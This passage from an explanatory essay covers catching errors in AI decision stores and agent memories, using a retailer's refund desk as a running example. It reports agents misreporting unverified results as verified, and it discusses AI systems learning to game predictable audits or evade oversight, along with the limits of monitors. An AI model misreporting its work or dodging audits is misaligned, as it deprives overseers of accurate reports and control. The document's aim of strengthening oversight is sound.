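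The researchers' own system, Anti-Persistence, reached 60%. It keeps the records and their outcomes, writes a lesson for the current task when past results suggest it will help, and then discards the lesson. A bad lesson can therefore affect only one task directly, though it can still influence later ones through the record of that task. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit their account of error reproduction, but these do not prove that one caused the other. Stored lessons may also do badly because they leave out details that matter.

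Repeatedly rewriting the same lessons seems particularly harmful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares several ways for agents to store experience as they work through a stream of puzzles. Agents that kept the raw records scored 76.6%, those that added new lessons without changing old ones scored 50.0%, and those that rewrote their lessons in place scored 43.2%. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so small errors build up. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems it had drawn its lessons from.

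This is an argument for the retailer to keep the original requests, decisions and reasons, even if the system works from a summary. If the summary is wrong, staff can write a new one from the originals, as long as they first exclude refunds the system paid under the old summary.

### Wrong beliefs in long tasks

A mistake can also spread within a single task, when an agent adopts a false belief early and bases later steps on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. They had a language model read each run in full and trace the failure to its origin.

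The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the resulting false belief or faulty plan and used it again. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, they never mentioned it, and in another 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

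Noticing a problem did not fix it either. Agents or their tools flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents tried a correction in 34. Only four of these corrections removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the error, so the same problem returned in another form. Meta's appeals process similarly restored posts but left the cartoon in the bank.

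Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it. A rule against storing unsourced claims would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other remedy. Human review might have caught the fault in 31 runs, but it was never the most direct remedy.

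These figures describe only runs that failed, so they do not show how often a false belief leads to failure. The judgements about remedies are also hypothetical, because Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the remedies in place. In 59% of the 88 runs with a human label, the language model placed the start of the fault within one step of that label, although the model and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions.

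### Linking memories to their evidence

If contrary evidence is often available and agents rarely use it, a system could make the evidence easier to reach. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built a memory called WikiTrace to do this. It stores each lesson with a link to a summary of the run that produced it, and a further link to the full record of that run. The agent starts with the lessons and is instructed to follow the links when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails.

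The researchers first examined 355 failures, across several memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judged that in 52% of them, the agent failed by following something in its memory. The lesson was wrong in 70 of these cases. In 41, the lesson was sound but did not apply to the task, in 45, the agent misused a valid lesson, and in the remaining 28, it overlooked a better one. In one example of a wrong lesson, a memory system had stored the rule that a household task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had no way to check that run.

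On eight sets of tasks, the agent scored an average of 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and links. The links also reduced how often it failed tasks it usually solved without memory, from 6.5% to 4.5%. Running the agent again without memory produced such failures 9.7% of the time, which means many of these failures are ordinary variation. Failures that the judge traced to wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13. The links added 17% to the cost of each task.

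In the three simulated environments, the agent opened an earlier run in only 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. What it read changed its plan in 43% of the attempts in which it looked. The advantage over lessons alone was 10.4 points when the agent looked because something had gone wrong or a lesson seemed doubtful, and 3.7 points when it looked without such a reason. A refund system would have fewer of these reasons to look, since a wrong refund goes through without an error. The retailer would have to require it to check earlier cases, at least for large refunds.

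Lee and colleagues note that a link to the evidence lets an agent check a lesson but does not make the lesson true. If the evidence is wrong, following the link will only confirm the mistake. The memory in their experiment also stayed fixed during testing, so the results show that links improve individual decisions, but not that they stop mistakes from multiplying as a store grows.

At the refund desk, the kettle decision would need a link to the courier's tracking record, and the toaster decision would need a link back to the kettle decision.

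## How can a growing store of decisions be kept consistent?

Two of the retailer's employees will eventually decide similar requests in opposite ways. If the system stores both decisions, the next customer's refund will depend on which decision more closely matches the wording of her request. Hospital laboratories have the longest practical record of preventing such conflicts.

### Correcting a rule with an exception

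A pathology laboratory tests blood and other samples, and a pathologist may add a comment explaining the results to the patient's doctor. Paul Compton, a computer scientist in Sydney, and his colleagues developed *ripple-down rules* to automate such comments. The software applies rules, and an expert corrects it in the course of ordinary work. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, describe the procedure:

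1. The software reaches a conclusion about a case, and the expert sees that it is wrong.
2. The software finds the stored case that prompted the rule behind the wrong conclusion, and lists the differences between the two cases.
3. The expert picks one or more differences that justify a different conclusion.
4. The software adds these as an exception to the old rule and stores the new case with it.

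The stored cases are called *cornerstone cases*, and no new rule may change the conclusion for any of them. In a later version that allows several conclusions per case, a new rule could affect any cornerstone case, so the software shows the expert one whose conclusions the rule would change. The expert adds a condition to exclude that case, and the software repeats the check until the rule affects no cornerstone cases. Experts usually have a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases.

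Suppose the retailer's software has the rule "refuse any return more than 30 days after the order", which came from a lamp returned on day 41. The lamp's buyer blamed the courier, but the tracking record showed delivery on day 2. When the kettle request arrives on day 33, the software refuses it. A member of staff disagrees and writes the exception "unless the customer blames the courier". The lamp's buyer also blamed the courier, so the software shows the staff member the lamp case and prompts her for another condition. She changes the exception to "unless the return is within 30 days of delivery". This covers the kettle, returned 26 days after delivery, but not the lamp, returned 39 days after, so the software accepts the exception and stores the kettle as its cornerstone case.

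The check caught her first attempt, a bad exception, only because the lamp's buyer had complained about the courier. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that this validation is incomplete. It protects the cornerstone cases, but not the many other cases that the software handled correctly and nobody stored.

### What the laboratory figures show

PEIRS, the first such system in clinical use, ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a survey of systems in routine use, a trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, most of them while it was running. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports. Its developers put its accuracy at 95%, which would mean about five wrong comments a day, but a pathologist checked the comments before they went out. The hospital stopped using it when a new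 information system was installed that could not exchange cases with PEIRS.

A commercial successor has been used on a much larger scale. In *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), Compton, Peters and colleagues reported that one laboratory added over 16,000 rules and interpreted 6 million cases in 29 months, or one new rule for every 375 cases. According to the survey, the median time to add a rule was a minute or two. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules to one system in its first year, and about 10 hours or less in each later year, as it grew to 3,000 rules.

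Experts can therefore maintain thousands of rules without being overwhelmed, but these figures do not measure how often the rules are wrong. Experts add a rule only when somebody notices an error or wants an extra comment, so the count excludes unnoticed errors.

Checking has also become much rarer since PEIRS. Beamtree (2023), the company that now sells the software, describes a study of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The software released about 6.4 million of them (85.4%) without a person's check. It held back results it did not recognise and those a pathologist had marked for checking when writing the rules. The release rate does not measure how many of the released reports were wrong. If 1% had been, that would have been about 64,000 reports.

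Compton and colleagues tried to make the software flag when it might be wrong. For each sequence of rules, it records the range of values in each field from past cases and issues a warning when a new case falls outside that range. An exception written for a £30 kettle would trigger a warning the first time the software applied it to a £900 television. When the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, every error came with a warning, but about 40% of cases had an unnecessary one. In a larger test with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all. The method checks each field separately, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

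Ripple-down rules can also correct another system. On his home page, Compton describes wrapping them around software such as a trained model, whose answer stands unless a rule overrides it. A retailer could do this with a case store. If the system wrongly matched a request to the kettle decision, staff could write a rule based on the difference between the two cases and leave the kettle decision in the store, since it was correct.

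### Precedent

Courts have a similar problem. In legal systems that follow precedent, a court must decide a new case the same way as an earlier one unless the two differ in a way that matters. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, use a formal version of this idea by the philosopher John Horty. Each relevant fact is a *dimension*, and its possible values are ranked by how strongly they favour each outcome. A stored case $c'$ with outcome $o$ binds a new case $c$ if

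$$v(d, c) \ge_o v(d, c') \quad \text{for every dimension } d$$

where $v(d,c)$ is the value of dimension $d$ in case $c$, and $\ge_o$ means "favours outcome $o$ at least as much as".

Suppose staff refused a return after 20 days. A longer delay favours refusal, so they must also refuse a return after 25 days if the other facts are equal. They could still accept or refuse a return after 10 days, because the shorter delay gives them less reason to refuse. The same is true of a return after 25 days if the box is unopened and the first customer had opened hers.

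Whether a refusal binds a new return depends on the direction of the difference between the two cases, whereas a similarity score measures only its size. The refusal does not bind a return after 19 days, even though that return is almost identical to the one staff refused, but it does bind a return after 300 days, which is much less similar.

The disadvantage is that the retailer must list the relevant facts in advance and decide which outcome each one favours. Precedents also bind less often as the list of facts grows. If ten facts vary independently and without ties, a randomly chosen precedent has a 1 in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ chance of binding a randomly chosen new case.

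Someone who disagrees with a precedent can *distinguish* it or *overrule* it. Distinguishing means pointing to a relevant difference and deciding the new case differently, while the old decision stays in force. An exception in ripple-down rules does this. Overruling means declaring that nobody should follow the old decision any more. If staff pay the customer on day 25 and can't distinguish her case from that of the customer they refused on day 20, they must either overrule the refusal or accept that the store contradicts itself. Software can detect such a contradiction by comparing the new decision with each stored case.

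### When missing facts matter

Odekerken and colleagues apply the model to police analysts who judge whether online shops are fraudulent. Software can count the complaints against a shop, but someone has to start a purchase to find out whether its advertised safe payment option is real. The researchers call a case *stable* if the precedents give the same result whatever the missing facts turn out to be. If the case is not stable, the system lists the facts that could change the result.

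In their example, analysts have already judged one shop untrustworthy. It had a terms and conditions page, a fake payment option, two complaints and no trustmark, which is a seal from a certification company. A new shop has six complaints and no trustmark. The software has found no terms page but may have missed it, and nobody has tested the payment option. The system shows the analyst that testing it could settle the matter. The option turns out to be fake, so the new shop is at least as bad as the old one on every point, with or without a terms page, and the analyst doesn't need to check anything else.

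Trying every combination of missing facts would soon become impractical. Six facts with six possible values each have 46,656 combinations. If the values of each fact can be ranked in a single order, the software only has to test the most and least favourable combinations.

A national police force uses a simplified version of this system, in which the analyst still makes every decision. A refund desk could use the same idea to decide when staff should look at the tracking record. The record could change the outcome of a return on day 34, but not of one on day 12, which is within the limit.

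An analyst who disagrees with the precedents can't just add the new decision to the store. The analyst must choose one of four options:

- leave the new decision out of the store;
- remove every earlier case that requires the opposite outcome;
- correct the facts recorded for those earlier cases;
- correct the facts recorded for the new case.

Removing the earlier cases amounts to overruling them. Leaving the new decision out is easier, but the next analyst will then get the old advice with no sign that a colleague rejected it. Odekerken and colleagues suggest that a conflict between the new decision and earlier cases may come from an earlier mistake, a change in how people interpret the facts, or an unusual new case. Leaving the new decision out makes sense only when the new case is unusual.

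The same researchers extended the system in *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (2023) so that people can store a decision without knowing all the facts. The decision then applies whatever the missing facts are, so the software must check every possibility for contradictions. Suppose staff have stored a refusal for an opened item returned on day 20, and now want to refund a return on day 22 without asking whether the box is open. The software would not store the refund until they had asked, because the precedent requires a refusal if the box is open. If the user insists on a decision that contradicts earlier cases, somebody still has to revise those cases by hand. Odekerken and colleagues leave an automatic method for future work.

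### A casebook that stops when decisions conflict

Moderation API, which sells software for moderating online content, offers a case store called the casebook. Whenever a moderator allows or rejects an item, the casebook stores the content, the ruling, the moderator's name and the labels that the customer's policies had put on the item. It also counts how many later items each case has been used to decide. By default, the software's own decisions do not become cases, which prevents it from making copies of copies, the process that can spread a mistake at the refund desk. Customers can make exceptions with a setting that adds an individual decision with no named moderator.

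Moderation API explains that the casebook rules on new content in two situations. If a moderator has already ruled on exactly the same message, the casebook applies that ruling. Otherwise, it rules only if there are several very similar cases and enough of them agree. A case counts only for content with the same kind of label, which is a simple, automatic way of distinguishing cases. For example, a rejection for spam is no precedent for a message that the policies have not flagged as spam, so if a user removes the spam from a rejected message and reposts it, the new version goes to a person. The casebook also needs more evidence to allow something the policies flagged than to reject something they let through.

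When two cases give opposite rulings on similar content, the casebook applies neither ruling to new content that resembles them, and people review that content until a moderator resolves the conflict. The moderator can allow all the content in the group or reject all of it, and cases with the opposite ruling then stop applying. The moderator can also keep both rulings, in which case an exact repeat of earlier content gets the same ruling as before, and content that is only similar still goes to a person.

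Stopping is safer than picking the closer match, and it adds little work when conflicts are rare. But the casebook can detect a conflict only after people have ruled both ways. Once several moderators have wrongly rejected a harmless joke, the casebook rejects similar jokes without sending them to a moderator. Because of this selective feedback, no moderator gets the chance to rule the other way, and the conflict count stays at zero.

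Correcting a case does not undo its past effects. Before a moderator deletes a case, the casebook shows how many items the case has settled, but those items keep their outcomes after the deletion. A retailer would also need to pay the customers it had wrongly refused under the deleted decision.

### Trace2Policy: testing new rules on past cases

The Chinese logistics company SF Express has tried writing general rules from expert decisions and revising them as errors accumulate. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviews appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Software recorded the screens, clicks and typing of two expert auditors over 555 reviews. An AI model turned the recordings into 476 usable records of what the auditors looked at and why they decided as they did, and a language model drafted rules from these records.

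The researchers then refined the rules in eight rounds. In each round, they applied the rules to past cases, compared the results with the auditors' decisions, and sorted the errors by whether they came from missing, wrong or conflicting rules. They grouped errors with the same cause so that one change could fix several.

One early rule rejected any appeal whose record showed a code for shared liability. Accuracy later dropped from 90% to 70% in a single round, partly because the company's software displays the current code, which the auditor may have changed during the review. Rewriting the rule to rely on the auditor's comments restored accuracy to 90%. These percentages are rough because each round used only 10 to 20 cases. A case store could easily have the same problem if it records the outcome of a decision as a reason for it.

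During a 22-day deployment, auditors still reviewed every case. Five or more errors with the same cause triggered another revision, which usually changed one or two rules. The team tested each change on past cases and rejected it if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points.

That test is weaker than the one in ripple-down rules, which protects every cornerstone case individually. On the 993 past cases that the team used most, a change could break about 20 more decisions than it fixed and still pass. It could also break 100 and fix 100 without changing the accuracy. But the team could replace a rule that was wrong from the start without writing exceptions around every old case that depended on it.

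On those 993 cases, the revised rules agreed with the auditors 79.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the language model they replaced. But the team had used these cases to develop the rules. On 1,462 cases that it had set aside, the rules scored 77.3%, and approving every appeal would have scored 76.6%. The difference is about ten cases, well within the margin of error. The rules rejected only 29% of the appeals that the auditors had rejected.

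Zha and colleagues argue that every change needs to be tested on past cases. In their example, someone with experience of the work replaced the 62 rules with a simple four-rule decision tree without testing it first. Language models following the tree scored 67.5% on 40 new cases, compared with 76.4% for the first draft of the original rules, a shortfall that a test would probably have revealed.

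A separate experiment gave less support for the test. The researchers ran an automated version, in which language models revised the rules, with and without the test. Without it, the system was just as good at approving and rejecting appeals, and about 4 to 5 points better at choosing the category for each decision. The test may have been too sensitive to help. It used only 15 cases, so a net loss of one correct answer lowered accuracy by 6.7 points and cancelled the whole round of changes. A retailer should test new rules on several hundred past requests, and check each request whose outcome changes as well as overall accuracy.

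The auditors' decisions are also an imperfect standard, because the auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding. If they tended to go along with it, the measured accuracy is too high, and errors take longer to reach the trigger of five. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to evaluate a system.

They also suggest gradually letting the system's high-confidence cases skip human review, but their own data give reason for caution. On 139 cases, the system reported high confidence in 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. About 24% of its high-confidence decisions were wrong, barely below the 26% for all decisions.

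### Consistent mistakes

A serious objection to all these methods is that they protect early decisions whether or not they were right. Suppose the retailer's policy allows returns for 30 days, but a new employee refuses one on day 20. The precedent rule then requires refusing every otherwise identical return from day 20 to day 30, so one mistake removes 11 of the 30 days. If the first decision had been a refund on day 28, the software would have flagged the refusal as a contradiction. The earliest stored decisions therefore deserve the most careful checking.

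Ripple-down rules can also preserve the mistake. An employee who wants to pay a customer on day 22 must name a difference between this request and the refused one. If there is no relevant difference, a busy employee may pick an irrelevant one, such as the colour of the product. The customer gets her money, but the wrong refusal stays in place with a meaningless exception attached.

Bad rules can make a model's decisions worse. When Zha and colleagues gave two strong language models no rules, the models scored 82.7% and 84.2% on the 139 cases. With the first draft of the rules, they scored only 74.1% and 77.0%. The researchers think that the models followed the written rules even when their own reasoning was better. Rules that people had refined were more useful for choosing categories, but the models were still less accurate at approving and rejecting appeals than they were with no rules.

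The reply to the objection is that precedent has always come with a power to overrule earlier decisions. A consistency check can even help, because it reveals a disagreement the first time someone decides differently, whereas a plain case store would keep both decisions without flagging the conflict. I find this reply convincing only where someone has the power to overrule and uses it.

In the Colombian cartoon case, the image stayed in Meta's bank even after appeals succeeded. The retailer therefore needs a named person who can overrule a stored decision, and staff need a quick way to send that person disputed decisions. Expiry dates can prompt a review of decisions that nobody has had a chance to dispute.

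Overruling a decision also means reviewing the later decisions and exceptions that staff based on it. When the retailer overrules the day-20 refusal, software can list the later refusals that depended on it and have no other precedent to support them. It can also list every exception that staff attached to the refusal, because ripple-down rules store each exception with the case that prompted it. A person must then decide which exceptions record a real difference between cases and which, like the one based on the product's colour, only served to get around the mistake.

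## How can people find errors in cases they no longer see?

A retailer can overrule a stored decision only after somebody notices it is wrong. Selective feedback makes errors hard to notice, because staff see none of the decisions the system makes most confidently. If staff disagree with its best match on 30 of the 100 requests it escalates each day, they still can't tell whether its error rate on the 900 it settles alone is 0.1% or 10%.

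Hospitals have the same problem. Doctors learn for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they order the definitive test, and they mostly order it for patients who already look ill. A model's accuracy on tested patients may therefore differ a lot from its accuracy on all patients. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, medical researchers call this *verification bias*, and machine learning researchers call it *selective labels*.

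*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) shows why a system cannot solve this problem by monitoring its own results. The paper studies systems that accept an answer when a quick automatic check is confident and otherwise run a reliable one. If the quick check becomes confident about nearly everything, the system almost never runs the reliable check, so it cannot detect that its error rate has risen. The paper proposes also running the reliable check on a small random share of the cases where the quick check is confident.

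### What complaints leave out

Suppose the system wrongly refunds 30 customers a day and wrongly refuses 10, and half of those refused complain. The retailer then hears about five errors a day, all of them refusals. If the retailer makes the system more generous in response, complaints will fall while wrong refunds rise, and the change will look like an improvement. Meta's appeals over the Colombian cartoon were also one-sided, because only people whose posts Meta had removed could make them.

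Many people don't complain even when a mistake hurts them. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It flagged a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were plainly visible failures. Many users sent a single message and left, but even in longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening messages, failures were much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible. A customer who is refused £30 has more reason to object than someone using a free chatbot, so complaints would probably reveal more than 12% of wrong refusals.

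The people who give feedback may also be unusual. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta measures the quality of AI agents that serve businesses' customers. They cite evidence that explicit feedback is sparse and comes largely from a small group of users. A retailer that corrected its stored cases only in response to complaints would mostly fix the problems of the customers who complain most.

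### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to get human judgements on cases that a system handles alone. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from Christiano's blog on controlling AI, describes the procedure:

1. When the system needs a human judgement, it predicts what a person would say if asked.
2. It acts on that prediction.
3. A random draw with a small chance of success (0.001% in the post) determines whether the system really asks a person.
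4. If it does, the person receives the relevant context and answers, possibly long after the system has acted. The system learns from the answer.

The loop is counterfactual because the system usually acts on what a person *would have* said. The refund desk already does something like the first two steps. When it refunds the toaster because staff refunded the kettle, it in effect predicts that they would decide the toaster request the same way. It lacks the other two steps, which would test that prediction.

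Since few cases reach a person, the person can spend an hour on one, or a group can discuss it. The system would then learn to predict careful judgements instead of hurried ones. Christiano's reasons for referring any cases to people are that overseers need practice and the system needs examples. A system that predicts people poorly needs to refer cases often. If the refund desk referred 0.001% of its 900 daily decisions, a person would see one every 111 days, which is far too seldom for a system that only compares descriptions.

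### What random selection guarantees

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* notes that in ordinary supervised training, the labelled examples may go out of date after release, and the model may rely on patterns that held in them by coincidence. In Christiano's alternative, people label a random sample of the cases the system meets in use, and training continues on those. The checked cases then differ from the unchecked ones only by chance, so a system that does well on a large checked sample must be doing about as well on the rest.

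This holds only if nobody can predict the selection. If the retailer audited only refunds above £100, staff would learn nothing about smaller ones, and customers who learned of the rule would claim £99. The system must not be able to predict the selection either. An adaptive system that knew which requests staff would check could learn to handle those well and neglect the others, much as the Atari agent of 2017 learned to die in a place its overseer did not recognise as dangerous. The retailer can prevent this by drawing the sample from the day's log each evening, after the system has committed to its decisions. Christiano considers the full precautions excessive for most present systems and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographic random numbers to choose the sample.

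The guarantee covers averages, so it gives little protection against rare disasters. A 1% random audit has a 99% chance of missing a single disastrous decision, and even if it caught the decision, it would be too late to prevent the harm. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano splits the problem of making AI do what people want into two parts: handling low-stakes situations, where a few bad decisions don't matter much, and handling catastrophes. Random audits suit only the low-stakes part.

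Random selection also doesn't show how the system will handle next month's requests. Wei Dai, restating the idea in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, warns that a system might perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a change. Christiano acknowledges that the scheme does not stop a system that is trying to remove people from the process.

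### How long a mistake survives

Suppose staff check a random 1% of the decisions the system makes alone, or nine a day. A wrong stored decision goes unchecked through $n$ reuses with probability $0.99^n$. Its first check comes after 100 reuses on average, and with 95% probability within 299. How long that takes depends on how often the system uses the decision:

| Reuses of the wrong decision | Average time to first check | Time to first check with 95% probability |
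|---|---|---|
| 40 a day | 2.5 days | 7.5 days |
| 1 a day | 100 days | 299 days |
| 1 a week | 1.9 years | 5.7 years |

At £30 per refund, the average loss before the first check is £3,000 in every row, far less than the £36,000 lost if a mistake is reused 40 times a day and nobody notices for a month. But the saving depends on staff recognising the error and correcting the stored decision behind it as well as the refund they checked.

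The same audits also measure the overall error rate. If 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, 300 random audits would find no errors only 4.9% of the time. After 300 audits without an error, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This takes 33 days at nine audits a day. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits without an error, or 11 months, and the system could change a lot in that time.

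Common failures are much easier to find than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of the items would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. It proposes giving auditors wide discretion over what to examine but choosing some items at random, so that trends over time are meaningful.

### Which decisions to check

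Staff could spend the same time reading stored cases instead of checking decisions. If the desk relies on 4,500 precedents and staff read nine a day in random order, they will take 250 days on average to reach any particular one. That is much sooner than the 1.9 years in the table for a wrong decision that the system reuses once a week, but far too late for one it reuses 40 times a day, which it would have repeated 10,000 times by then. The two methods take equally long for a wrong decision reused about three times a week.

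Reviewers who read stored cases also miss errors that occur when the system applies a correct decision to the wrong request. The retailer should therefore spend most of its review time sampling decisions and the rest reading precedents that no one has checked in a year.

Checking every decision at the same rate is wasteful when some cost far more than others. Suppose 880 of the 900 daily decisions concern £30 and the other 20 concern £600. The retailer can make the chance of an audit proportional to the amount while still doing nine a day:

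| | Chance of audit | Audits a day | Average loss before a wrong stored decision is first checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same rate for all** | | | |
| £30 requests | 1% | 8.8 | £3,000 |
| £600 requests | 1% | 0.2 | £60,000 |
| **Rate proportional to value** | | | |
| £30 requests | 0.7% | 6.2 | £4,270 |
| £600 requests | 14.1% | 2.8 | £4,270 |

The results then need weighting. Suppose a month of 270 audits finds three wrong decisions among the £600 requests and one among the £30 requests. Each error among the £600 requests represents about 7 similar decisions, and the one among the £30 requests represents about 142. The weighted estimate is therefore about 163 errors in 27,000 decisions, or 0.6%, compared with an unweighted rate of 1.5% (four in 270). The estimate is imprecise, since one more error among the £30 requests would nearly double it.

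If staff check only the decisions that an automatic monitor has marked as suspicious, they may miss the worst errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compares a language model's labels for LinkedIn records with blind human readings. In a pilot audit of 350 records, people found 62 cases that the model had failed to flag, but only 8 that it had flagged wrongly. The missed cases caused an estimated 91% of the resulting bias (90% interval: 58% to 99%), and nobody would have found them by reading only the flagged records.

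*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of checks on American food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged payments brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged payments raised that number to 25. Even flagging every error the AI could detect would not have revealed the types it couldn't. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises drawing some of the unflagged sample from the kinds of case where the monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of cases.

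### Letting audits set the threshold

A procedure by Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, would supply the random checks that iRAG's autonomous state lacks. At the refund desk, staff would check every request whose similarity score falls below a threshold, plus a random share $\gamma$ of those above it. Each time a check shows that the system's proposed decision was wrong, the threshold changes by

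$$\eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that staff would check that request. It equals 1 below the threshold and $\gamma$ above it. The retailer chooses $\alpha$, the share of the system's errors that is allowed to escape, and $\eta$, the step size.

With $\alpha$ at 10%, $\gamma$ at 1% and $\eta$ at 0.001, an error found above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.089, because that error represents about 100 that staff would not normally see. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.0001, so the system becomes stricter much faster than it relaxes.

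Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape stays within $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$ of the target, where $n$ is the expected number of errors the system proposes. This holds without assumptions about the requests or the quality of the similarity scores. But the bound is loose when errors are rare. With the settings above, it guarantees a share within 5 percentage points of the target only after 22,000 errors, which would take over a year at 50 errors a day. A variant that limits wrong decisions as a share of all requests comes within 1 percentage point of its limit after 110,000 requests, which would take 110 days.

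When Gibbs and colleagues tested their approach on 7,040 language-model responses to unsafe requests, the share of errors that went undetected was close to the target. On a second, smaller set, the share was slightly above the target for two of the three methods they tried. Their theory assumes that the auditor is always right.

### Why the auditor should decide first

An auditor who sees the system's answer may accept it without checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. A refund auditor who must justify every disagreement has the same incentive to agree. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught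 errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

If the auditor decides before seeing the system's answer, agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing. According to Wei Dai's post, Christiano's scheme must hide the system's output until the person has answered, because otherwise a prediction can make itself come true by influencing the answer. A comment on the post adds that hiding one system's output may not be enough when several systems make predictions about the same thing. For example, if auditors use a drafting tool that searches the same case store, the tool can still show them the stored mistake.

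In several recent evaluations, people make their judgments before they see the automatic ones. In *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, three people judged each of 100 runs, and the software locked their answers before revealing the automatic labels. In 87 runs, the majority agreed with the automatic label on whether the agent had noticed bad data and checked it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) goes further by having people write their own marking criteria before they see the model's answer or the automatic score.

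Luo and Gao describe a working system in which an automated judge and a human reviewer separately label each sampled conversation. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then makes the final decision. Top annotators then audit a sample of those decisions.

In the first such audit, Luo and Gao measured the *net detection rate* of Meta's automated judges, which is the share of real failures they flagged minus the share of sound conversations they wrongly flagged. The judges had been in production for over a year, and their individual components looked acceptable. But for failures caused by the agent's own abilities, the rate was −0.022, no better than chance. People working alongside the judges had been making up for this weakness. After repeated audits and revisions, the rate rose to 0.550, though Luo and Gao cannot say which changes caused the improvement.

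Human reviewers made mistakes as well, scoring 0.611 on the same measure in the final audit. This matters at the refund desk because auditors' mistakes can outnumber the system's. Luo and Gao give a formula for the share of cases that reviewers will report as errors:

$$y = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

where $p$ is the true error rate, TPR is the share of real errors that reviewers catch, and FPR is the share of correct decisions they wrongly mark as errors. If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong and auditors misjudge 2% of cases of either kind, they will report errors in about 3% of cases, and two thirds of those reports will be mistaken. The retailer can estimate the auditors' error rates by slipping in requests with known answers, then solve the formula for $p$. This won't help if whoever wrote the known answers misread the policy in the same way as the auditors.

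At five minutes each, nine blind audits take 45 minutes a day. The desk can mix them in with the 100 escalated requests so that staff don't know which ones the system has already settled. It would also have to hide the payment from the customer's account page, because seeing it would reveal the system's answer. Complete agreement between auditors and the system should arouse suspicion. Luo and Gao treated reviewers' accuracy as unmeasurable, rather than perfect, once the human labels stopped differing from the audit reference late in their study.

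### When the record cannot show drift

For a retailer, software that monitors only the system's own logs is a limited substitute for audits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that such a monitor cannot always detect whether the system has drifted from its goal. Suppose two courses of events would leave identical logs, but the system has drifted in only one of them. The monitor must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same logs does not remove this limit.

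Their example is a bibliography entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year. The entry may point to a real paper or an invented one, and a reader cannot tell which without searching the literature. The courier's lockers create the same difficulty at the refund desk. The messages, similarity scores and refunds can be identical before and after the courier starts using the lockers, although only the earlier refunds were right.

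The result applies only where two such histories are possible. Software can still detect when staff start contradicting stored decisions or when fewer requests match a stored case. It can also check anything the record fully determines, such as whether a refund exceeded the purchase price. For tasks that people can check only by sampling, Li and colleagues recommend periodic audits that use reliable answers from outside the record.

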